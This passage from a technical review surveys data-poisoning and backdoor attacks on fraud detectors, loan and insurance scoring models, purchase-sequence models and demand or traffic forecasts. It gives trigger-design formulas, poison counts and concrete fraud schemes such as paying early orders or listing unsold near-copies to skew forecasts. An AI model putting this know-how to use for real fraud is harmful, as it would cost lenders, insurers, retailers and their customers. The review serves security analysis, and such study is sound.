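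The defence worked least well on the active-learning system. Theft fell by up to 71% in some simulations but rose by 31.89% in one set. The paper's introduction lists this last figure as a reduction, but the detailed results show an increase. With weekly retraining, theft rose by up to 38.70%. Without the defence, this system had already been one of the hardest to rob, so it had less room to improve.

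Against an attacker with full knowledge, the defence reduced theft by between 18% and 84%, but the detectors still never caught the attacker. This attacker could test frauds on a copy of the hardened detector but created them with the same method as before. The researchers left attacks designed to defeat the defence for future work.

False positives also rose, by between 13.37% and 82.72% depending on the model. A detector that wrongly stopped 5,000 of every 100,000 genuine transfers would then stop between about 5,670 and 9,140. A bank would have to weigh the prevented thefts against the cost of investigating these transfers and the annoyance to its customers.

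The defence works mainly by stopping the attacker's first attempts, which then cannot poison the next model. It was less effective against later frauds on accounts where the first attempt had succeeded. In one set of three simulations with the SVM, the amount stolen still grew by an average of 256% a week. Paladini and colleagues conclude that the detector was already poisoned by then and adapted to the attacker's behaviour. However, only four of the 90 victims in those simulations had no fraud blocked, and the growth could also have come from the shift in their profiles or from the attacker's planned increases.

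The researchers compared their defence with two methods that look for unusual records, and neither method helped consistently. The frauds imitated the victims' own transfers, so they did not stand out.

### Better imitation and larger thefts

Two master's theses from the same university developed this kind of attack further. Both students had an adviser who also worked on the study by Paladini and colleagues, so the theses are not independent replications.

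In *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2021–22), Ventura built on an earlier thesis by Monti, one of Paladini's co-authors. Ventura's attacker could control more details of each transfer and combined several models into one surrogate. Ventura tested eight detectors, with 15 victims and attacks lasting up to eight weeks.

With full knowledge and a cautious strategy, the attacker stole from about €975,000 to more than €2.5 million through transfers within Italy. Monti's attacker stole at most €750,000 under the same conditions, but from twice as many victims. Transfers to foreign accounts, which the detectors rated as more suspicious, brought in only €70,000 to €175,000. With partial knowledge, the detection rate was between 0% and 50%, whereas in Monti's work it was always above 58%.

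It is harder to believe that customers would not complain when the sums are larger. A theft of €2.5 million from 15 customers comes to about €167,000 each within eight weeks. Even the lowest total for transfers within Italy is €65,000 per customer. Ventura's results show that a better surrogate and more control over each transfer make frauds much harder to detect, but these advantages help with evasion as well as poisoning.

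In the thesis *AdvBench* (2022–23), Biarese adapted five more attack methods, most of them designed for images, and tested them on five detectors that retrained every two weeks. Four of the new methods calculate which small changes would lower the surrogate's fraud score fastest. These four got frauds past the detectors more often than methods that use only the surrogate's decisions, but they stole far less money, except when the attacker knew everything about the detector. Biarese attributes this to a less precise surrogate. Biarese also treats every successful evasion of a regularly retrained detector as a poisoning attack. The fraud does enter the training data, but it may not change any later decision.

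*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes an experiment on insurance claims in which flipping 5% of the labels at random cut the share of frauds that the model caught from 88% to 47%. This shows that a fraud model can be sensitive to wrong labels, but the attacker in the experiment could change labels directly, and the 5% poisoning rate is over 200 times the highest that Paladini's attackers reached with limited knowledge. Such a large drop in detection would also probably show up once the true labels arrived.

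### Paying first and defaulting later

A fraudster can avoid the problem of complaints by creating records whose labels are correct. *Data poisoning in action*, an undated article by the security company F-Secure, describes an online shop that uses past orders to predict whether a customer will pay. The attacker first places and pays for several orders, using the same name, address and other details that the later fraudulent orders will use. The shop correctly records the early orders as paid, and the next model learns to predict that similar orders will be paid for. The attacker then places the fraudulent orders and doesn't pay.

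This is closer to targeted poisoning than to a backdoor, as F-Secure calls it, because the orders carry no added mark. It is also a clean-label attack, because the early orders are correctly labelled and no victim will dispute them. The attacker has to pay for these goods but can keep or resell them. The attack is limited because the first unpaid orders reveal the account, and the shop can block it without waiting for the model to be retrained.

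The article mentions two ways to change a label after the shop has recorded it. A late payment can change an order's label from fraudulent to legitimate, and a fraudster can ask customer support to "correct" a record. Shops need both procedures for honest customers.

F-Secure tested the attack on an invented dataset of 200 points with two features each, not on a shop or real orders. Changing the decision on one chosen point took 21 poisoned points against logistic regression and 12 against an SVM with a curved boundary, or about 10% and 6% of the resulting training sets. The curved boundary could bend around the chosen point, while a straight one cannot. When the aim was to lower overall accuracy, logistic regression was more vulnerable. Its accuracy fell from 91.5% to 53%, while the SVM's fell from 95% to 81.5%. A shop that chose the more flexible model because it withstood general damage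 could therefore be more exposed to a customer who wants a few particular orders approved.

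## Can a hidden trigger be planted in a model that scores loans, claims or payments?

The fraudsters in the retraining simulations had to test every transfer and could take only as much as the detector allowed. A backdoor would suit them better, because the model would approve any application, claim or payment that contained one chosen pattern. Researchers have planted backdoors in most of the common models for tabular data, including XGBoost. Nearly all of these results come from public datasets in which the attacker could rewrite fields freely. An attempt to plant a backdoor in a vehicle-insurance fraud detector mostly failed.

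### Why a table is harder to mark than a picture

An attacker can put a white square in the corner of almost any photograph as a trigger. The columns of a loan record have different units and meanings and no fixed order, so the attacker has to choose a suitable value for each one separately.

Categories further restrict the choice of trigger. Many models can't process a word such as "renting", so the training program often gives each category its own column, with a 1 if it applies and a 0 if it doesn't (one-hot encoding). Only one of the housing columns can contain a 1, so a trigger that puts a 1 under both "renting" and "owning" creates a record that no application form could produce.

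Numeric fields have limits too. If a lender offers loans between €1,000 and €40,000, a loan of €43,900 stands out. Some fields also depend on others. The monthly instalment follows from the amount, the interest rate and the term, so an attacker who changes only the amount leaves an instalment that doesn't match it.

Researchers have no agreed measure of how visible a trigger is in tabular data. They can compare images by adding up the differences between pixels, but in a loan application it isn't clear whether €500 of extra income is a bigger change than a switch from "renting" to "owning". *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) suggests that a good measure would compare each field with its original value and check whether the fields still fit together, which may require someone who knows the business. The paper leaves the design of that measure to others. In papers on tabular triggers,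 "stealthy" therefore usually means that certain automatic detectors missed the trigger, and a loan officer might still find the record odd.

### Common values in an uncommon combination

Suppose a lender has 100,000 past loans, and an attacker picks these four values as a trigger:

| Field | Trigger value | Share of past loans with this value |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | €8,000 | 5% |
| Term | 30 months | 4% |
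| Purpose | Furniture | 6% |
| Repayment day | 17th of the month | 3% |

Each value occurs in thousands of loans and would pass any check on a single field. If the four fields are independent, about one loan in 278,000 has all four values (0.05 × 0.04 × 0.06 × 0.03). In that case, there is about a 70% chance that the lender's data contain no such loan. Real fields are rarely independent, so an attacker would look for a combination that doesn't appear in whatever data they can see.

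The attacker then adds records that contain this combination and are labelled "repaid", even though they show the low incomes and missed payments of typical defaulters. After retraining, an applicant with a bad credit history asks for €8,000 for furniture, over 30 months, with payments on the 17th. If the attack has worked, the model predicts that this applicant will repay.

The model has to learn that the values matter only in combination. The lender has about 5,000 genuine loans of €8,000, some of which ended in default, and these keep the model from treating the amount alone as a sign of repayment. A trigger that combines values therefore tends to need more poisoned records than a single value that no genuine loan contains.

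### Four datasets and five models

Pleiter and colleagues tested both kinds of trigger. Their datasets described 589,000 loans, 581,000 patches of forest, 11 million simulated particle collisions and 100,000 objects from a survey of the sky. Three of their five models (TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer) were transformers, neural networks that learn which features to consider together. The other two were DeepFM, a neural network that explicitly models pairs of features, and XGBoost.

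The researchers created an out-of-range trigger by setting a feature to its maximum plus 10% of its range. For loans of €1,000 to €40,000, that would be €43,900. They created an in-range trigger by setting three important features to their most common values. In both cases they changed the labels of the poisoned records to the target class. In a separate clean-label test, they put an out-of-range trigger only on records that already belonged to that class.

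| Attack | Typical success rate | Weakest results |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-range, one to three features | Close to 100%, usually with 0.5% poison or less | XGBoost reached 96% on the collision data with 1% poison |
| In-range, three features | Close to 100%, with up to 3% poison | SAINT averaged 90% on the sky survey; DeepFM ranged from 81% to 99% on the loans |
| Clean-label, one out-of-range feature | Above 90% in most tests | SAINT failed to reach a satisfactory rate on the forest and sky data; XGBoost reached 83% on the forest data |

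The smallest successful attack in the paper used 37 poisoned records, or 0.01% of the training set. It targeted a TabNet model that predicts tree cover type from the forest data, so it isn't evidence that 37 records could poison a loan model. The same attack took 121 records when the poisoned records kept their correct labels. On the loan and collision data, keeping the correct labels required about twice the poisoning rate.

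The researchers also tried other in-range values as triggers. Using the minimum or maximum of each feature required poisoning no more than 0.4% of the training records in nearly every test, while using the most common value could require up to 3%. They preferred the common values because these seemed less likely to attract attention. For a lender with 100,000 past loans, 3% is about 3,000 false records.

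The choice of feature mattered mainly when there was little poison. At a poisoning rate of 3%, almost any feature worked as an out-of-range trigger, but at lower rates a badly chosen feature could need at least 20 times as much poison as a good one. Features with tightly clustered values worked better than evenly spread ones, likely because the models received rescaled values. If a feature is spread evenly over its range, a trigger 10% beyond the maximum is only about 2.1 standard deviations above the average. If most values lie close together and a few are extreme, a trigger set the same way can be many more standard deviations above the average.

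One of the high success rates, for the in-range trigger on the collision data, is misleading. That trigger made even the clean model predict the target class in most cases, so poisoning could change few of the predictions.

The tests also leave out the attack that would be easiest for a patient fraudster, which is to take out loans with the trigger values and repay them. This creates poisoned records with both ordinary values and correct labels. Pleiter and colleagues changed one condition at a time, so they didn't test that combination. They also chose trigger features by their importance to the model, without considering whether an applicant could set them. For example, the lender assigns the credit sub-grade, which was an influential feature in their tests.

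### How CatBack handles categories

Earlier attacks on tables had mostly used numerical features. Tajalli and colleagues found a way to include categories by turning them into numbers, calculating a trigger and then turning the numbers back. If a category occurs *c* times and the most common one occurs *M* times, its number is

(*M* − *c*)/(*M* − 1).

The most common category gets 0, and a category that occurs only once gets 1. If two categories are equally common, a small offset gives them different numbers.

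Suppose 5,000 loans were for cars, 3,000 for furniture and 1,000 for medical bills, and these purposes are converted to the numbers 0, 0.40 and 0.80. The trigger is an amount added to that number. Adding 0.40 turns a car loan into a furniture loan and a furniture loan into a medical one. It would push a medical loan above the highest valid number, so a medical loan stays as it is. Two records with the same trigger can therefore have different purposes, and an investigator who looks for one repeated combination may find none.

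To choose the amounts, the attacker first trains a model on the converted data. The attacker then looks for the list of additions *δ*, one for each feature, that gives the lowest average value of

−log *f*(*x* + *δ*) + *β*‖*x* + *δ* − *m*‖₁ + *λ*‖*x* + *δ* − *m*‖².

Here *x* is a record from outside the target class, and *f* is the probability that the attacker's model gives to the target class. *m* is the list of the most common values. The first term is small when the altered record already looks like the target class. The second adds up the distances from the common values and the third adds up their squares, so both are smaller for records that look ordinary. The researchers set *β* and *λ* to 0.1. Finally, the attacker adds *δ* to randomly chosen training records, changes their labels to the target class and converts the categories back into words.

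Tajalli and colleagues tested the attack on census records, a bank's marketing calls, card transactions, and the forest and collision data. With 1% of the training data poisoned, it succeeded more than 90% of the time in most tests. XGBoost doesn't provide the gradients needed to search for a trigger, so the researchers designed the trigger on TabNet and then used it against XGBoost. It still succeeded at least 93% of the time. An attacker who could see only a tenth of the data did almost as well on the three largest datasets, but succeeded only 52% to 83% of the time on the marketing data, the smallest of the five.

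The first term of the formula makes the trigger push a record towards the attacker's preferred decision even when the model has not been poisoned. The reported tests start at 1% poison, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from the backdoor and how much from evasion.

At a poisoning rate of 2%, CatBack succeeded on 93% to nearly 100% of the census records. The in-range trigger of Pleiter and colleagues succeeded on only 2% to 19%, although it had come close to 100% on most of their own datasets. But against XGBoost, a crude trigger made of random valid values did slightly better than CatBack, with 99.98% against 99.5% on the census data and 99.7% against 97.3% on the marketing data. On the other three datasets, nearly every attack on every model succeeded. A lender that uses boosted trees may therefore be as vulnerable to a simple trigger as to a carefully calculated one.

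The results for card transactions may not show that a trigger can make fraud pass as genuine. When the target class was "genuine", every reported success rate was above 99.8%, but about 99.8% of the transactions in that dataset are genuine anyway. The paper's formula counts all triggered inputs, including those that already belong to the target class. If the test included genuine transactions, a model unaffected by the trigger would have scored about the same. When the target class was "fraud", the trigger made the models classify 86% to 100% of inputs as fraud. This shows a working backdoor, but its effect would be to block honest customers' transactions.

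Tajalli and colleagues also uploaded poisoned versions of the five datasets to Vertex AI, Google's commercial service for training models. Its AutoML tool prepares the data and builds the model automatically. With 2% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded between 97% and 100% of the time, and the service gave no warning. This is good evidence that routine automatic processing doesn't remove this kind of backdoor. However, the researchers were the customers, so they could upload any data they liked. An outsider would first have to get the poisoned records into the customer's database.

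### Success on health claims, failure on vehicle fraud

In *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024), Kühlem, Otten and colleagues tested backdoors on two insurance datasets, training a LightGBM model and a neural network on each. Four of the six researchers work at Debeka, a German insurer.

The first pair of models predicted how much a health-insurance customer would claim, using 11,123 training records. In one attack, the trigger was a customer with heart disease who lived in York and worked as an accountant. The poisoned record also described the customer as a smoker with diabetes, whose claims would normally be high, but gave a low claim of 12,645. One added record halved the prediction for an identical customer. After a few more, predictions also fell for other customers who matched the trigger. Two other triggers worked about as well, and the models' average error on ordinary customers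 did not trend upward. The researchers suggest that a broker might try this because cheaper premiums bring more sales and larger bonuses.

The second pair were used to detect fraud in 15,420 vehicle claims from a real insurer, 6% of which were fraudulent. The attacker usually had to add at least 200 identical copies of a fraudulent-looking claim, labelled as genuine, to move that claim below the decision threshold of 0.5. The most effective trigger included a misspelling of "Mercedes" that occurred only three times in the training set. With this trigger, 40 copies were enough to get the copied claim past the neural network, but other claims with the trigger passed reliably only after the attacker added more than 200.

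Identical copies are easy to spot, so the researchers also varied every field outside the trigger. All three triggers then failed against LightGBM, even with 1,000 poisoned claims added to a training set of 12,335. One trigger worked against the neural network on the original claim, but not reliably on other claims.

Kühlem and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the data. The health dataset has few columns, and some of its influential categorical columns contain several rare values, which are useful for a trigger. The vehicle dataset has more columns and fewer such values, so a trigger may need to use more columns.

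The goals also differed. Any reduction in a predicted claim can lower the attacker's premium, but a fraud score has to cross the threshold before the decision changes. The fraud models also flagged claims unusually often. The LightGBM model caught 88 of 92 frauds in the test set but wrongly flagged 639 of 1,450 genuine claims.

The training settings help explain why poison had so little effect on that model. Each fraud counted about 60 times as much as a genuine claim. In the earlier leaf with 14 frauds and 6 legitimate transfers, nine poisoned records were enough to change the decision, but with this weighting it would take more than 800. Each leaf also had to contain at least 170 records, compared with 27 in the health model, so a small group of poisoned claims could not form its own leaf. The model had at most 56 trees, compared with at least 129 in the health model, so there were fewer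 rounds to fit the unusual records.

A further experiment supports this explanation. Allowing the fraud model more leaves made no notable difference at first. When the researchers also reduced the minimum leaf size to 20 and allowed more trees, the model became far easier to attack. Because they changed these settings together, it's unclear which one mattered most. The neural network for health claims was also much larger than the one for fraud, with 52,291 adjustable parameters compared with 701, but shrinking it didn't make it more resistant.

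Even the successful attack would face obstacles at a real insurer. A routine search for duplicates would remove repeated rows, and the researchers themselves had deleted about 1,100 duplicates when preparing the health data. An insurer might also drop the column that contains the trigger because it adds little to the prediction. A customer who lies about age or address to match the trigger risks losing cover. For models that an insurer uses internally, Kühlem and colleagues consider the risk from outsiders relatively low and the risk from insiders with access to the data higher.

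### Purchases as a trigger

Some banking models take a customer's purchases, in order, as input, with each purchase recorded as a merchant category code, a number for a type of shop. In *Hiding Backdoors Within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2024) attacked such models on three public datasets of bank customers. The models predicted whether a customer would leave the bank, was in one of two age groups or the other, or was married, but none of the tests concerned fraud or credit.

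The attacker added one or two rare shop-type codes to the end of 10% of the training sequences and reversed the labels of those sequences. A customer could later activate the backdoor by buying something at the right kind of shop. This trigger is more practical than most fields in a loan record, because it may cost only a few euros and doesn't require a lie. One or two rare codes were usually enough, but common codes needed a sequence of four or five. On one dataset, a network that processes purchases in order responded only when the codes came at the end, so the customer's next purchase could have switched the trigger off.

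An attacker would find it harder to supply the poisoned training data than the trigger. To poison 10% of a training set of 100,000 bank customers, the attacker would need 10,000 poisoned histories. Some backdoors also failed, especially in a transformer on the customer-loss data and a convolutional network on the customer-loss and age data. Even the clean models were right only 55% to 64% of the time on classes of roughly equal size, so they had learned little about the customers and are a poor guide to a model that a bank would trust with important decisions.

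Ermilova and colleagues also built two versions that are harder to notice, but both need control over the model itself. In one, the attacker starts with a clean model and changes only the weights that represent two rare codes. The model then behaves exactly as before for every customer without those codes. It gave the attacker's answer for 82% to 86% of triggered sequences on the marital-status data, but only 41% to 76% on the other two datasets.

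The other version has one output for ordinary customers, another for customers with the trigger, and a built-in detector that chooses between them. The poisoned output gave the attacker's answer at least 95% of the time. Someone who compared the model's structure with the agreed design would probably notice the extra parts. Both versions would suit a dishonest supplier, but a customer who can only make purchases could not create either.

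### A trigger split between several lenders

When several lenders train a model together, the central server averages the weight changes they send. It never receives their customers' records, so it can't check for false labels or odd values in the data.

In a distributed backdoor, an attacker controls several participants and gives each a different part of the trigger. Suppose the trigger has six fields and three dishonest lenders each poison their data with a different two, so no lender's data contain the whole trigger. In the earlier logistic regression, the attacker had to lower the sum *s* by more than 1.20 to get a planned fraud approved. If each pair of fields lowers *s* by 0.5 after averaging, two pairs lower it by only 1.0, but all three lower it by 1.5, which is enough.

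Xie and colleagues tested this kind of attack on loan data in 2020. Tajalli and colleagues say the trigger set the six features with the least influence on the model above their maximum values in the dataset. A lender could catch those values with a range check. Xie and colleagues also reported that unimportant features made better triggers, but Pleiter and colleagues note that this finding rests on only two comparisons. Their own tests on 60 numerical loan features often showed the same pattern for two of the transformers, but they found no clear rule across all their datasets.

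Splitting a trigger usually means adding more dishonest participants, who might strengthen the attack even without the split. The full title of *SoK* (2026), a review of distributed backdoors, includes the question of which change is responsible. The number of participants also matters in practice for a group of banks. Banks that train together know each other and have signed contracts, so an attacker would probably have to break into several of them at once.

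### Poisoned examples at prediction time

A lender could avoid training a model by using TabPFN-2.5 or TabICL, which classify each case using labelled rows supplied with it. With 40 poisoned rows among 2,000, Nassiri and colleagues got every triggered attack in their first dataset past these systems. The success rate stayed above 91% whichever features they used for the trigger. On a second dataset, of traffic from internet-connected devices, ten poisoned rows were enough for a success rate of at least 99.7%.

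This attack is a borderline case of training-time poisoning. As in ordinary poisoning, the attacker tampers with the labelled examples from which the system derives its rule, but the model's weights stay as the supplier delivered them. If the lender replaces the poisoned rows, the backdoor is gone by the next decision, whereas a poisoned XGBoost model would keep it until somebody retrained the model. A lender that fills the examples with recent customer records could also admit new poisoned rows every day without ever running a training program.

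In the same experiments, XGBoost accepted none of the triggered attacks, but only because the researchers had trained it on clean data. The comparison therefore can't show which kind of system is more resistant.

Nassiri and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker who can't alter any row but can influence which genuine rows the operator supplies. They filled up to 20% of the examples with correctly labelled rows that lay close to the opposite class. Accuracy did not fall systematically, even on the hardest tenth of the test cases, so selection looks like a poor way to reduce a model's overall accuracy. They didn't test whether careful selection could change the decision on one chosen case, which is what a fraudster would want. Both datasets contained network traffic, so results for loans or payments could differ.

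### What public benchmarks can show about a real lender

The experiments give strong evidence that most common tabular models learn the backdoor once the training data contains enough suitable false records, and that their accuracy on ordinary cases hardly changes. This held for several kinds of model, many datasets and Google's commercial service, so a lender can't assume that XGBoost will be unaffected by such records.

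The experiments are much weaker evidence about whether an attacker could create those records. In most of them, the attacker could set any feature needed. In the card-fraud dataset that Tajalli and colleagues used, 28 of the 30 columns are mathematical mixtures of confidential original fields, so a cardholder would not know which purchase produces a given value. None of the loan experiments limited the attacker to editable fields, a restriction that made the malware backdoors of Severi and colleagues much less effective.

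Labels are another obstacle for an outsider, who can't assign them as the researchers did in all but the clean-label tests. A lender records a loan as repaid only after the borrower has repaid it, and it learns the outcome only for loans that it approved. An outsider's poisoned records therefore have to come from applications that already look fairly safe, and the model learns less about the trigger from these. In the earlier logistic regression, four poisoned records were enough because the model scored them as almost certain frauds. If the model gives the records a risk of only 5% without the trigger, the same calculation requires about 154. On the loan data, Pleiter and colleagues needed only about twice as much poison when the labels were correct. This may be because their models were right for just two-thirds of the loans and so must have scored many repaid loans as risky.

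Most benchmark models are also trained only once, on data that don't change. Tajalli and colleagues shifted a quarter of the columns in two datasets and retrained the models on the changed data. The backdoor's success rate fell to between 19% and 24% with TabNet but stayed above 91% with SAINT. How long a backdoor would last at a lender may therefore depend on which model the lender uses.

The insurance study shows that much can depend on an operator's own choices, such as the weight given to fraud cases and the minimum leaf size. A lender therefore can't tell from published success rates how many poisoned records its own system would tolerate. It could measure this by adding triggered records to a copy of its training data, with the trigger only in fields that an applicant controls, and retraining with its usual settings.

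## Can poisoning steer demand forecasts and traffic control?

A fraud score changes a bank's decision only when it crosses the threshold, but a retailer's order can change with every unit of a forecast. Suppose a retailer takes delivery of a product every four weeks and expects to sell 100 units a week. At each delivery, it orders enough to bring its stock up to

forecast × 4 + 50,

where the 50 units are safety stock, a reserve against unexpectedly high sales. The target is 450 units. If an attacker raises the forecast to 130, the target becomes 570, and the retailer buys 120 units more than it needs. If it sells 10,000 products and the other forecasts stay the same, the average forecast rises by only 0.003 units.

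A supplier would profit from the larger order, while a competitor might prefer a forecast that is too low. If the forecast is 70, the retailer stocks 330 units when customers want 400, so it loses 70 sales. The attacker doesn't need to produce an exact forecast, because even a forecast of 115 would add 60 units to the order.

Researchers have steered forecasts of traffic, weather and electricity data towards curves they chose, and have planted a backdoor in a simulated self-driving car. The forecasting experiments used no sales or shipment data, and no orders or traffic lights depended on the forecasts.

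### Moving the forecast for one product

Linear regression is a common way to forecast demand. It works like logistic regression, except that the weighted sum of the features, such as price and season, is itself the forecast. An attacker can poison this kind of model so that the forecast for one chosen product changes while the model's overall performance stays about the same.

The mathematics is simple if training minimises the sum of squared errors without a penalty on large weights. Suppose the attacker adds *k* records with the same features as the target product and a false sales figure *y*\*. If the clean forecast is *ŷ*, the new forecast is

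*ŷ* + (*y*\* − *ŷ*) × *kh*/(1 + *kh*).

The number *h*, known as leverage, measures how unusual the target's features are among the clean records. Its average over *n* clean records is *p*/*n*, where *p* is the number of weights. With 10,000 records and 20 weights, the average is 0.002.

A fairly unusual product might have a leverage of 0.02 and a clean forecast of 100. If every poisoned record lists sales of 200, the attacker needs 22 of them, a poisoning rate of 0.22%, to push the forecast just past 130. A product with average leverage would take 215 records, because more of the clean data resembles it.

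The other forecasts also change, since all products share the same weights. Across the clean training records, the typical (root-mean-square) change is the target's change divided by √(*nh*). For the unusual product, this is 30/√200, or about 2.1 units. If the model's typical error was 20 units before the attack, it rises to 20.1, too little to notice. For the average product, the change is 6.7 units and the error rises to 21.1. As with the decision tree's leaves, attacking an unusual target takes less poison and changes other predictions less.

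Getting such records into the data may be easier than in banking, because recorded sales automatically become the labels. Suppose an online marketplace forecasts demand for a new product from the attacker's rival. The product has no sales history, so the model relies on its category, price and season. The model doesn't use delivery time as a feature. The attacker lists 11 near-copies of the product with delivery times so long that nobody orders them. After two weeks, the marketplace has 22 records with sales of zero, enough to lower the forecast for the rival's product from 100 to about 69. Every sales figure is correct, so this is a clean-label attack.

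### False figures in the recent past

A sound model can also produce a wrong forecast if the latest figures it receives are false. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016) studied an attacker who tampers with the recent values fed to a fixed, known model. Despite the paper's title, this is evasion, because the attack doesn't change the model. It becomes poisoning if the operator later retrains on the false values, which is likely in forecasting because recent sales figures are used first as inputs and later as training data.

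An autoregressive model predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the previous ones. In the paper's example, the latest value has a weight of 0.5 and the one before it a weight of −0.6. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the forecast for Wednesday is 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4. The forecaster then treats 0.4 as if it were a real value, and gets −1 for Thursday and −0.74 for Friday. (The values are measured from an average, so they can be negative.)

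An error in one day's figure therefore spreads through all the later forecasts. Adding 1 to Tuesday's value raises Wednesday's forecast by 0.5 but lowers Thursday's by 0.35 and Friday's by 0.475. With a model like this, an attacker who can only add to the figures, such as a competitor placing false orders, could still lower a later forecast.

The attacker looks for the changes *δ* to the recent values that minimise

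*w*₁(*f*₁(*δ*) − *t*₁)² + … + *w*ₕ(*f*ₕ(*δ*) − *t*ₕ)².

Here *f*₁ to *f*ₕ are the forecasts for the next *h* days, *t*₁ to *t*ₕ are the values the attacker wants, and the weights *w* are how much each day matters to the attacker. The limits on *δ* depend on the attacker. Someone who controls hijacked computers can add a limited number of false visits to a website each day, whereas a trader with a store of fuel has one total to spread over all the days. No attacker can produce every forecast curve, because two recent values can't set three forecasts independently.

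Alfeld and colleagues tested attacks on a model fitted to US natural gas prices from 2014. The model used the last five days of prices to forecast the next ten. One attacker wanted high forecasts on the fifth and tenth days, and the other wanted low ones. Both could only increase the past values, up to a small total. The first attacker came close to the target on both days. The second got a low forecast on the tenth day but had less success on the fifth, because that would have required lowering some of the past values.

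The attacker in these tests knew the model and saw all the recent values before changing any. An attacker without access to the model can still work out its weights if it is linear and they see enough consecutive forecasts. A supplier who receives a retailer's forecasts every week may see enough to do this.

### A trigger and a target pattern in a curve

A forecasting model may produce a value for each of the next 12 hours or 30 days. An attacker who plants a backdoor in one therefore chooses a whole curve, called the target pattern, rather than a single answer such as a fraud model's "approve". The trigger is a short sequence of small changes to the recent values in the model's input.

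Suppose a shop sells about 100 units of a product every day. In a hypothetical attack, the trigger is four days of sales at 103, 98, 102 and 97, and the target pattern is a week at 110, 120, 130, 140, 130, 120 and 110. The attacker inserts the trigger, immediately followed by the target pattern, at several dates in the sales history. The training program cuts this history into overlapping windows and trains the model to predict the later part of each window from the earlier part. After retraining, the model forecasts a busy week when it receives the four-day trigger.

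*BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this kind of attack for models that forecast several related series together. The attacker can alter the training data but doesn't control the training. A separate neural network generates each trigger from the values just before it, using a surrogate model and the two-level search described earlier. It can't use later values, because an attacker on a live system has to choose the trigger before those values exist.

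The researchers capped the size of each change and favoured triggers whose ups and downs cancel out, so that they resemble ordinary noise. A regular customer could produce a similar pattern by moving purchases from one day to the next. The researchers also placed the poison where a clean model forecast worst, after a test on traffic data showed that these points were the easiest to attack.

The researchers tested the attack on five sets of measurements, three from road traffic, one from weather and one from electricity transformers. Each model received 12 time steps and forecast the next 12. The trigger lasted four steps and the target pattern seven. They poisoned 3% of the time steps and 30% of the variables, such as individual road sensors.

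Attack success rate is poorly suited to forecasts that are curves, so the evaluation uses two average errors. The first compares forecasts on clean inputs with what actually happened. The second compares forecasts on triggered inputs with the attacker's pattern, so a low value means that the attack worked. The table shows averages over three neural networks for a cone-shaped pattern, and includes a simple attack with a random trigger for comparison.

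| Data | Ordinary error, clean model | Ordinary error, BackTime | Distance from pattern, clean model | Distance from pattern, random trigger | Distance from pattern, BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (PEMS03) | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 21.99 | 17.52 |
| Traffic (PEMS04) | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 30.01 | 26.17 |
| Traffic (PEMS08) | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 34.69 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 23.76 | 15.49 |
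| Transformers (ETTm1) | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.41 |

On the first traffic dataset, the poisoned models followed the attacker's curve about as closely as they normally followed real traffic. The attack also worked on models that the attacker had not used as a surrogate, though less well on TimesNet, where the distance from the attacker's curve fell only from 28.63 to 20.83.

Random triggers achieved much of the improvement, bringing the forecasts much closer to the pattern on four of the five datasets. The designed triggers helped most on the third traffic dataset and against TimesNet, which random triggers did not affect on the first traffic dataset.

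The ordinary errors also need some caution. On three datasets, the poisoned models forecast better than the clean ones, and on the weather data their error was a third lower. Poisoning is unlikely to improve a forecast that much, so the results probably vary a good deal between training runs, and that variation could hide a small loss of accuracy.

### How much data the attacker has to alter

The 3% in these experiments includes only the points where an attack starts. Each attack changes 11 time steps, four for the trigger and seven for the pattern. If the altered stretches don't overlap, they cover 33% of the history of each chosen variable, or about 10% of all values in the dataset. Lin and colleagues report that the attack still worked on one traffic dataset with half as many starting points.

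For the shop, 3% of two years of daily sales is about 22 starting points. The target pattern in the example contains 160 more units than seven ordinary days, so an attacker who could influence the data only by shopping would have to buy about 3,500 extra units to insert it at all 22 points. Anyone who can edit the sales database could make the same change without buying anything. This kind of backdoor therefore suits an insider, an intruder or a company that supplies the data much better than a customer.

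Lin and colleagues tested whether two time-series anomaly detectors could spot a change on this scale, and both did little better than guessing. A later test, by researchers with a competing attack called BadTime, found BackTime easier to detect. It measured how often a detector rates an altered point as more suspicious than a clean one, where guessing gives 50%. On the transformer data that both teams used, the rate was about 53% in Lin and colleagues' test and 63 to 64% in the later one. On another transformer dataset, one detector reached 80%. The two teams inspected different parts of the data, which may explain some of the gap.

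### Longer forecasts and delayed effects

Twelve steps of the traffic data cover one hour, which is too short a forecast for ordering stock. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to forecasts of 96 to 720 steps, and 720 steps of hourly data cover 30 days.

The effect of a brief disturbance normally fades over such a long forecast. To make it last, BadTime splits the trigger among several series and places each part where it has the most influence. For instance, temperature can affect electricity demand several hours later, so a false temperature reading should come several hours before the false demand. An attacker might also alter a shop's charcoal sales data to change its forecast for burger buns, which would leave less sign of the attack in the buns' own sales history.

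The choice of which training examples to poison also matters. BadTime poisons some examples whose real future resembles the target pattern and others whose real future differs from it as much as possible. The first kind are easy for the model to learn. In the second kind, the ordinary features predict a different future from the false label, so the model has to rely on the trigger. Using both kinds worked better than using either alone.

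The researchers tested six types of model on seven datasets of electricity, weather and exchange-rate data. By default they poisoned 10% of the training examples, though they report that 1% was enough for an effective attack. The attacker's target pattern was a hump over the first 55% of the forecast. Averaged over all 42 combinations of model and dataset, the forecast's distance from the target, measured on standardised data, was 0.288 with BadTime and 0.673 with BackTime. A clean model would have scored about 0.72, so BackTime had little effect here. BadTime raised the average error on clean inputs by only 0.7%.

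They varied the length of the forecast for one model, TimesNet, on one transformer dataset. The figures show the distance from the attacker's curve.

| Time steps forecast | Clean model | BackTime | BadTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.336 |
| 192 | 0.848 | 0.768 | 0.465 |
| 336 | 0.904 | 0.781 | 0.467 |
| 720 | 0.960 | 0.857 | 0.505 |

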